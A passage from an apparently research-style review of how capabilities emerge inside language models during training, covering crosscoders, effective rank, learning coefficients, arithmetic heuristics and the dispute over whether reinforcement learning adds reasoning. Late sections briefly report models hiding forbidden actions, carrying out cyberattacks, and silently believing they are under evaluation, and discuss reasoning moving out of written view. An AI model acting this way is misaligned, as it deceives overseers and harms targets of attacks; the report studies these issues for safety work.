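Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured each feature's importance separately at each checkpoint, using versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters. They estimated how much setting the feature to zero would shift the model's preference from the correct verb form towards the wrong one. They then divided the size of this effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its sizes at both, just as the relative decoder norm does with lengths.

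They checked the estimates by removing the ten most important features one at a time. In a comparison of Pythia checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens on one type of sentence, the actual damage had a rank correlation of 0.93 with their new measure but only 0.32 with the relative decoder norm. The high correlation mainly confirms that their estimate approximates a real ablation, since both measure the same thing. The low one suggests that a feature's growth shouldn't be treated as evidence that it matters for a task.

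Pythia's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans". By 4 billion, some responded to whole groups of words, such as plural nouns for people. New features kept forming after accuracy had levelled off, so these later features did not mark a new ability on this test.

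A crosscoder also misses part of what the model computes. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced the final Pythia checkpoint's activations with reconstructions from a crosscoder trained on three checkpoints, the loss rose by 0.54 nats, more than the benefit of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues measured. The loss rose by only 0.03 nats at the earliest of the three checkpoints, so the crosscoder reconstructed the least capable checkpoint most accurately.

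### When the output layer lags behind

Internal changes can come before an ability simply because the last step of the model is not ready. That step is the readout, a table of weights with one row for each token. The model scores token v by multiplying its final activations h by the token's row w_v. From one checkpoint to the next, the score changes by

Δh·w_v + h·Δw_v + Δh·Δw_v

A better answer may therefore come from better activations, a better readout, or both. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by applying one checkpoint's readout to another's activations. At step 1,000, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia incorrectly prefers "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but with the final model's readout, the same activations favour "are".

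By step 512, a probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. The model still chose between verb forms at chance, and no readout from another intermediate checkpoint did better. The activations contained the information, but not in a direction that any of these readouts used. By the definition of capability used here, the model could not yet do the task.

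He and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights. The readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, which includes the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. The learning rate's initial rise, or warm-up, also ends in this period, at step 1,430, so the training schedule might explain both changes. However, halving the warm-up in a small model did not shift the peak of its readout features.

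In models with 31 million parameters, each fourfold increase in the readout's own learning rate made the typical readout feature peak in half as many steps. With a faster readout, the gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed also closed sooner. Early in training, the fastest version's loss was 1.2 nats lower than the normal version's, but the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Each version was run only once, and the readout held 42% of the weights, compared with about 10% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

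These results make it harder to date early abilities. Information may form before a test of outputs detects it, and a probe may detect it before the model can use it. The problem shrinks later in training, when each checkpoint's activations work best with its own readout or a neighbouring checkpoint's.

### Effective rank

Crosscoders produce thousands of curves that someone has to interpret. Effective rank instead gives one number for how many directions a set of activations makes substantial use of. If p_i is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

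exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The result is 4 if four directions have equal shares of the variance, and about 1.2 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. Some researchers calculate the shares from standard deviations instead of variances, which would give about 2.2 in the second case. Values from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal et al., 2025) found that effective rank in Pythia and OLMo models first collapsed, then expanded two- or threefold, and then shrank again, all while the loss kept falling. During the expansion, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the later contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a science test, rose during both the expansion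 and the contraction.

The measure therefore picks up broad changes that the loss does not show. But many abilities improve during a contraction, and because the measure covers general text, it cannot be used to identify which of them, if any, is responsible. Li and colleagues also saw signs of further expansion and contraction late in the training of one OLMo model, so a contraction does not mark a unique stage.

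### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how much freedom the weights have to change without making the loss much worse. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. For small ε, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. Suppose a model has two weights and its extra loss is x² + y², where x and y are their distances from the best values. The low-loss region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If y has no effect on the loss, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, in the sense that fewer details of the weights matter. In practice, researchers estimate it by repeatedly nudging the weights at random around a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises.

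Researchers hope the coefficient will change when a model reorganises, even if nobody knows which mechanism to look for. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues reported such changes during transformer training. Barez and colleagues say the changes coincide with known stages of development, while Billa (2026) says in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* that they precede changes in behaviour, as they would have to for the coefficient to serve as a warning.

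The coefficient can also be estimated for one part of a model. Barez and colleagues describe a study by George Wang and colleagues that estimated it for single attention heads in a two-layer transformer. Heads with different functions had different curves, and the analysis revealed a previously unknown circuit for common token sequences with gaps in them. The method requires a lot of computation, and researchers have shown it working only on toy models.

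### A direct comparison

Billa compared these measures on the same kind of problem. Five models, ranging from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, each learned eight tasks (copying, reversing, comparing numbers, parity, addition, remainders, sorting and multiplication) at three levels of difficulty. This gave 120 cases of an ability appearing. Billa counted an ability as present once accuracy stayed above 10% for five checkpoints in a row.

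To decide whether a measure changed before an ability did, Billa correlated changes in the measure with changes in performance, shifting one series by up to 20 checkpoints in either direction. Billa counted the measure as a precursor if the correlation was strongest when the measure's changes came first and that correlation was stronger than 0.3.

| Measure | What it describes | Cases in which it came first |
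|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Spread of activations on one task | 86% |
| Effective rank of the Fisher matrix | Variety of gradients on one task | About 62% |
| Rank of gradient covariance | Variety of gradients across a batch | About 50% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Sharpest curvature of the loss | 17% |
| Local learning coefficient | Complexity near the current weights | 0 of 24 |

About half of the 41 possible shifts put the measure first, so a measure that matched best at a random shift would score about 50%. The gradient covariance result is therefore no evidence of a lead.

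The learning coefficient changed at the same checkpoint as performance in 23 of 24 cases and after it in the other. Billa suggests that the coefficient behaves differently in models that learn many tasks at once than in the single-task settings of earlier work. All 24 cases appear to come from the smallest model, so they do not show what happens in larger ones.

Effective rank led by about 700 steps in the smallest model, but the result depended on size and difficulty.

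| Parameters | Effective rank came first, all tasks | Addition, remainders, sorting and multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 87.5% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25.2 million | 25% | 75% |

Billa attributes the decline to easy tasks, which the larger models learned within a few hundred steps, while effective rank was collapsing for every task at once. The hard-task figures are more informative, but each percentage describes only four tasks, so 75% means three out of four, and random shifts would do at least that well nearly a third of the time. All sixteen hard cases together are more convincing, although they are not independent because the tasks shared the same models. The last row also contains an error, because three successes among the hard tasks would already be more than 25% of all eight tasks.

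The threshold for having an ability causes another problem. Billa treats chance accuracy as negligible, but parity has only two possible answers, so a model that had only learned to write "ODD" or "EVEN" would get about half of them right. Some of the easy abilities may therefore just be knowledge of the answer format. This matters less for the hard tasks, whose emergence dates moved by less than 15% when Billa raised the threshold to 50%.

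### What effective rank could not predict

It is more useful to know which ability will appear and when than to know only that something changes beforehand. Billa tested whether the lowest effective rank early in training predicted the order in which a model would learn its tasks. Across all tasks, the rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. Most of that correlation came from separating easy tasks from hard ones, which can already be done from the task descriptions. For pairs of easy tasks, the predicted order was right only 27% of the time.

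The most demanding test used pairs of tasks whose learning order changed with model size. At medium difficulty, for instance, the smallest model learned addition before remainders, while the 25-million-parameter model learned remainders first. Effective rank correctly predicted the direction of such swaps 26% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The minimum is also hard to interpret. For remainders it was close to 2 at every model size, which Billa connects to the circle on which a network can arrange numbers for modular arithmetic. But the minimum occurred within 200 steps, while the harder remainder tasks took between 2,500 and 16,000 steps to learn, so it cannot have come from a finished circuit of the kind that Nanda and colleagues found.

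The early collapse appeared again in Pythia, but without the task-specific lead. Effective rank changed after performance in the 160-million-parameter model, and results for the 410-million-parameter model were inconsistent. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, arithmetic was known to change around step 65,000, but effective rank showed nothing unusual there. Billa argues that ordinary text does not divide into separate tasks, so learning one skill does not leave a clean trace. The test sets may also have been too small, as some contained only 16 examples.

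### False signals

A crosscoder can show an abrupt change that did not happen in the model. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, Ge and colleagues found several features for long stretches of repeated text. Each appeared suddenly, lasted for a while, then vanished and was replaced by another with a similar direction. Nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such feature, so the model seems to have kept the concept throughout. The crosscoder split the concept into three features with a dictionary of 6,144 and into eight with a dictionary of 98,304. Ge and colleagues consider this splitting rare and found it mainly among features that are active very often. Someone who looked at only one of these features could still mistake a gradual refinement for a new ability.

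The autoencoder features that seem most important may be the least reliable. Many language models produce massive activations, a few extremely large values that can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders trained from different random seeds reconstructed this direction from different sets of features. Removing one of those features upset the balance among the rest and did a lot of damage, so these features ranked as the most important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in a second autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

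The usual score for an autoencoder, the share of variance it explains, did not reveal the problem. One autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features recurred in the affected models.

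Delisle and Tan tested autoencoders on finished models, not crosscoders, but their results suggest which findings to check. Pythia models were among the worst affected. Autoencoders with a penalty proportional to a feature's activity were largely unaffected, and Bayazit and colleagues used this kind of penalty. Ge and colleagues used one that levels off for strong features, so their ablations are worth repeating with a second crosscoder. Effective rank is also vulnerable, because when one direction holds 99% of the variance, the others have little effect on it. This may be less of a problem in the final layer, where both Billa and Li and colleagues took their main measurements, because the dominant direction was much weaker there in the one Pythia model that Delisle and Tan checked.

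Retraining the language model itself can also change the result. Barez and colleagues cite work by Oskar van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities and representations usually developed at similar stages across seeds, but some runs differed substantially. Billa reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether a 700-step lead is larger than the normal difference between two runs.

### Explaining a change afterwards and predicting it beforehand

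According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers typically analyse a finished mechanism, design a measure for it, and then apply that measure to saved checkpoints. They already know that the ability appeared, roughly when, and which component to examine. Likewise, researchers have matched changes in the learning coefficient to known events only after training, and nobody has used it to predict a transition in advance.

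The best advance forecasts of new abilities, such as those of Snell and colleagues, rely on models' outputs. As an example of prediction from internal signals, Barez and colleagues cite fine-tuning, where activity along directions associated with character traits predicts whether a model will become broadly misaligned. This result concerns how a model tends to behave more than what it can do.

To test effective rank prospectively, researchers would have to decide before training starts which measure and layer to use and how large a change counts as a warning. They would then have to record every warning, including those that no new ability followed. Billa's experiment could not reveal such false alarms, because every model eventually learned all 24 tasks. A measure that changed before each of those abilities appeared might also change many times when no new ability was about to appear.

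## Why are complex tasks harder to judge from the inside?

Effective rank didn't reveal the change in Pythia's arithmetic, but Billa at least knew which ability to look for. Naidu and colleagues could take their list of features from textbook algorithms, but no textbook lists the intermediate results a model needs to repair an unfamiliar program or plan an experiment. Open-ended research may not even have an agreed test of success to compare with an internal signal. Researchers can already record every weight and activation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that the main obstacle is complexity, not opacity. Even arithmetic has some of that complexity.

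### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A model can answer arithmetic problems correctly without a general method for them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They identified the components that mattered by replacing each component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measuring the effect on the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model then produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation.

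Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. The table shows how a few such rules could single out 158, the answer to 226 − 68. The first rule is the real neuron's, and the others are invented.

| Rule | Answers that fit every rule so far |
|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
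| The result is even | 16 numbers |
| The result leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | 158, 168 and 178 |
| The result is between 140 and 165 | 158 |

Each rule adds a little to the scores of many numbers, and no single rule determines the answer. 158 scores highest because all four rules add to its score, while only three add to the score of 168. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less.

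Even a good description of the rules did not show which sums the model would get right. The sums it got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than the sums it got right. But the combined push of those neurons towards the right answer was slightly weaker, and not strong enough to produce it.

Baeumel and colleagues had given a different account of the same Llama model, in which separate groups of neurons handle the hundreds, tens and units. The two accounts may overlap, because a neuron that responds to a particular units digit fits both. But each team decided in advance what kind of pattern to look for, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their rule types reflect human categories. The model may also use more than one kind of method. Beckmann and Queloz argue that general circuits and crude rules coexist in language models, so researchers should ask which handles a given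 task.

### When does a collection of rules arrive?

Nikankin and colleagues also traced the rules through the training of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using checkpoints 10,000 steps apart. The neurons that followed a rule at the end of training took on that rule gradually. At the average checkpoint, these neurons accounted for 79% of what all the rule-following neurons contributed to performance. The rest came from neurons that later lost their roles. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the model does not seem to have switched methods during training.

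The researchers conclude that the mechanism emerged steadily, not abruptly. However, they began their analysis at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. Their evidence shows that the rules kept changing after the model could already do many of the sums, but not how the ability first appeared. They would have seen the same results if there had been a fast change before step 23,000.

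Even with more closely spaced checkpoints, it would be hard to say when the capability emerged. The model starts to get a sum right when the combined score of the correct answer overtakes that of the best wrong one. The rule that puts the correct answer ahead may be no more important than the others, and it may differ from sum to sum. Accuracy on one sum could therefore jump without any abrupt change in the rules, and accuracy on all sums could rise smoothly as the model started to get different sums right at different times.

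### Two methods for the same sums

A network that solves a task may not use the algorithm researchers already know. Nanda and colleagues had found that a network can do modular addition by rotation. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the same task. Some learned rotation, which Zhong's team calls the Clock. Others learned a method the team calls the Pizza, and some ran several methods in parallel. Small changes in the architecture or starting weights could change which method a network learned, even with the same training data.

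The Pizza method takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. With seven numbers, 3 sits at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 205.7°. The midpoint between 0 and 1 lies in the opposite direction, at 25.7°. Both pairs add up to 1 modulo 7, and the midpoints of all such pairs fall on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line to give the answer.

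Unlike rotation, this method produces a weaker signal for some pairs of numbers than for others. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between 0 and 1 is 0.90 from the centre. The numbers 2 and 6 also add up to 1, but they are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. The network therefore needs other frequencies to compensate for the weaker signal from 2 + 6.

Accuracy cannot distinguish two networks that get every sum right using different methods, but someone who knew both methods could check whether the output scores depend on the distance between the two numbers being added. A progress measure designed for the rotation method might understate how much a Pizza network had learned. Researchers have described both of these methods for modular addition, but nobody knows how many ways there are to debug a program, and a measure built from one model's method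 may not work for another.

### The same ability in different components

Components can also change roles while the model keeps the ability. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuits for several simple language tasks during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual attention heads gained and lost roles, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. A researcher who tracked one head might have concluded that the model was losing an ability when another head had taken over its role.

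The opposite mistake is to assume that a component still does what it did earlier. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. In 12 language models, removing function vector heads impaired learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many of the function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

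Olsson and colleagues had linked induction heads to in-context learning, but they used a different test, which measured how well models predict tokens late in a text. Both results can be right. Early in training, an induction head may be a good sign that a model is learning to use its context, but by a later checkpoint the same head may have stopped copying while the model got better at using its context. Researchers therefore need to retest a component's label at each checkpoint.

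Tigges and colleagues' result is also somewhat encouraging. If the algorithm persists when the attention heads that carry it out change, researchers can track the algorithm instead of the heads. They would first need to know what the algorithm is, which is feasible for choosing the right pronoun but much harder for planning a proof.

### Necessary parts that are not enough

Singh and colleagues did not find gradual change in the parts of an induction circuit until they had isolated three of them. To repair a program, a model has to read the code, infer what the code should do, find the fault, write a correction and check it. Each step probably depends on many mechanisms, most of which already serve other purposes.

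In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in mathematical reasoning. They identified a small set of features involved in arithmetic reasoning. Removing these features substantially reduced a model's accuracy, while removing the same number of formatting or random features had almost no effect. But adding the reasoning features to the original model's activations recovered only a small part of the improvement from further training. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain as it writes, so a fixed pattern of activity cannot replace it.

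These features are necessary for the ability but not sufficient, so they are a poor marker of when it emerged. They could be present long before the model reasons well. The last part of the mechanism to form could be something as ordinary as retaining an earlier result for longer, and a different part might form last in another training run.

### Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning?

These difficulties arise in a long-running dispute about reasoning models. Developers often train such models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. Accuracy rises, sometimes dramatically. The dispute is whether the model has learned to reason in new ways or has become better at using abilities it already had before this training, when it was the base model.

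The main behavioural evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models caught up when both had many attempts, and did better on some tests. They concluded that this training makes good solutions more likely but doesn't enable a model to solve problems that its base model can't.

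Even 256 attempts may not show whether a model can solve a problem by reasoning. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. At 0.01%, the chance is only 2.5%, so failing all 256 attempts would not show that the solution was out of reach. One success would not show that the model can reason its way to the answer, either. On AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use for these comparisons, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right answer to a given problem.

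Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in reply that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning, and that this shows when researchers grade the written steps as well as the answer. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that longer training can let models solve problems that the base model cannot.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examine GRPO, a common training method that compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training signal for an attempt is

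(r − mean r) / (standard deviation of r + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its signal is about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every signal is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model could still acquire a skill on easier problems and then apply it to this one, so the argument does not rule out progress. It does explain why progress on the hardest problems is slow.

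To get past this point, Cai and colleagues first found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They trained it on about 20 worked solutions written by a stronger teacher, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models became able to solve more problems, but the teacher's solutions gave them outside information, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone could have produced the gain.

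### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

A newer experiment locates the improvement more precisely. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter base model alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each solution, but where the two models preferred different next tokens, at about 4% of positions, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

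| Method | Problems solved per attempt | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

A single opening word accounted for a third of the gain, perhaps because the trained model always starts its solutions with that word and it leads into a more careful style. Most of the rest came from later choices. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 19 times as often as the base model. Inserting such words by fixed rules did not produce the same benefit, so the content of the choices also mattered.

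The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, so it could carry out most of the steps once given a direction. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, which produced less varied solutions. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model uses existing skills.

However, 4% is still a fair amount of help. The combined solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model made about 250 choices in each one, and every choice influenced what the base model wrote next. Knowing what to choose at those points might reasonably count as a reasoning ability in itself. Zhang and colleagues show where in the text the improvement occurs, but not whether the knowledge behind those choices is new.

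*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly changes the ranking of tokens that were already likely under the base model, at points where the model is uncertain. The paper introduces a method that trains only at those points, using only the base model's own attempts and no reinforcement learning. The method matched or beat reinforcement learning on mathematical benchmarks. If these results hold, the base model's own attempts contained enough information to produce the improvement, at least on these problems.

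### Looking for new reasoning inside the model

Internal evidence should help settle whether the knowledge is new. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, supports the view that it is mostly old. The researchers activated reasoning directions in base models at the right moments and recovered up to 91% of the performance gap between base and thinking models, while intervening on only 12% of tokens. As in the token-swapping experiment, the trained model helped decide when to intervene.

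In 2025 Jake Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders an earlier step. They found a direction in the activations of a base Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Strengthening that direction made a reasoning model derived from the base model backtrack more often, but did not make the base model itself backtrack. The representation therefore existed before the reasoning training, which seems to have connected it to backtracking. The reasoning model was trained on another model's written reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to both kinds of training.

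Du, Tang and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model during reinforcement learning. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers, and they changed gradually. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and the starts of new steps. Those that weakened included features for the objects and units in a problem.

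The researchers then strengthened the first group of features in the original model.

| Model | Correct answer in the required format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with features strengthened | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

The intervention had mainly taught the model to put answers where the grading program could find them. It appeared to recover the full improvement, but the score changed much less when the researchers ignored the format and checked only the answers. The paper's summary says that these features recover around 80% of the performance gain, which readers could easily mistake for a claim about reasoning.

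Another 2,000 steps of training did improve the reasoning, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30% to 41%. But about 86% of the change in features had happened within the first 50 steps, before most of that improvement. A researcher who used this early change to date a new reasoning ability would instead have found when the model learned a formatting habit.

The autoencoder may also have missed relevant features. The researchers trained it on activations at the last token of each question, before the model began its solution, so its dictionary might not include features that appear only in the middle of a long calculation. Finding no new features in the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that training created none.

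Their behavioural check had a similar limitation. Using another small Qwen model, they picked 29 school-level problems that the base model had failed and the trained model had solved. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were well within its ability before training.

### The dispute in 2026

For small models and short mathematical problems, the evidence now favours the view that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Du, Tang and colleagues also find modest new reasoning after longer training, and Cai and colleagues use a teacher to extend the range of problems a model can solve. Both teams, like Zhang and colleagues, used models with at most 8 billion parameters in their main experiments. These results are weak evidence about the largest models, which may train for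 much longer on tasks such as software engineering.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions, as it was in the dispute over emergence. This report counts something as a capability only if the model can do it reliably. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts doesn't meet that standard, so training that raises this to 50 gives it a new capability, even if every mechanism was already there. A safety tester also has to consider how the model will be used. Someone who can check answers automatically and run the model thousands of times needs only one success, so for that person the base model already had the ability.

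### How much can circuit tracing explain?

A complete account of how the base and trained models work would make them much easier to compare. Circuit tracing is the most developed attempt to produce such an account for large models. Researchers replace the model's MLPs with a network of sparse features, then draw a graph of which features influenced which others in producing a single output token.

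In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only part of what the model did, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. By comparison, Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit accounted for 96% of a model's performance, but they tested it on four-token prompts and only on sums that the model got right. The trained model's AIME solutions averaged 6,504 tokens, and each token would need its own graph.

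Replacing part of a model also loses information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer typically made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit requires replacements in many layers, which could do more damage. Newer tools may be better, but researchers studying a complex ability still have to check that the simplified model has it.

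Some researchers think the tools are the problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary MLP neurons are sparse and predictable, and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Cammarata, their colleague at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier failures came from flawed architectures and weak tools. In an image model with an improved design, for example, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

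In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) finds the work convincing but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their secret architectures. The essay restates a result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that increase would be 0.058 nats. Learning the rare sums in the earlier example lowered the average loss by only 0.000045 nats, so the average could hide the destruction of hundreds of abilities of that size within this increase, just as it can hide new abilities.

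Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, describing every neuron would not explain an ability. Nikankin and colleagues could describe most of the neurons that mattered for arithmetic, but they still had to find out how those neurons combined and why some combinations failed.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models at levels of description other than individual components. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were improving faster.

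Another reason besides difficulty was that developers often check models by reading their written reasoning, which Lindsey fears will become less informative as models do more thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Recent incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, had also made it urgent to find out why models behaved as they did.

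Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Neel Nanda had led the work on modular addition, which is still one of the most complete explanations of a learned algorithm.

These decisions show that two leading teams don't expect to need a full explanation for their most urgent work. A full explanation may still be possible, and Goodfire's researchers are now more optimistic about one than they were before.

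### When a partial account is enough

A narrow question may need only a small part of the explanation. Simon and colleagues similarly say that theories of learning should leave out detail for the sake of insight, since a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world and of little use.

One narrow question is whether a model believes it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The second copy can succeed only if the description carries information about the original activation. Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did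 not say so.

The auditors did not need to know how Claude had formed this belief, but they had to check it because the training rewarded accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions. They therefore looked for the same result with independent methods, such as changing the prompt.

A partial account of a model's mechanisms is most useful for judging claims about new abilities when an intervention gives a positive result. If activating an old feature in an earlier checkpoint makes the model perform a task reliably, the mechanism for that task was already largely in place, whatever the rest of the network does. Researchers would have to confirm that the answers are better, not just better formatted, and that the intervention doesn't supply the solution itself, and test the intervention on the kinds of input that matter.

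A negative result is much harder to interpret without a fuller account of the mechanism. The direction that Ward and colleagues found did not make the base model backtrack. The mechanism that turns this direction into backtracking may not have existed yet, or it may have existed but needed a second signal that the researchers had not found.
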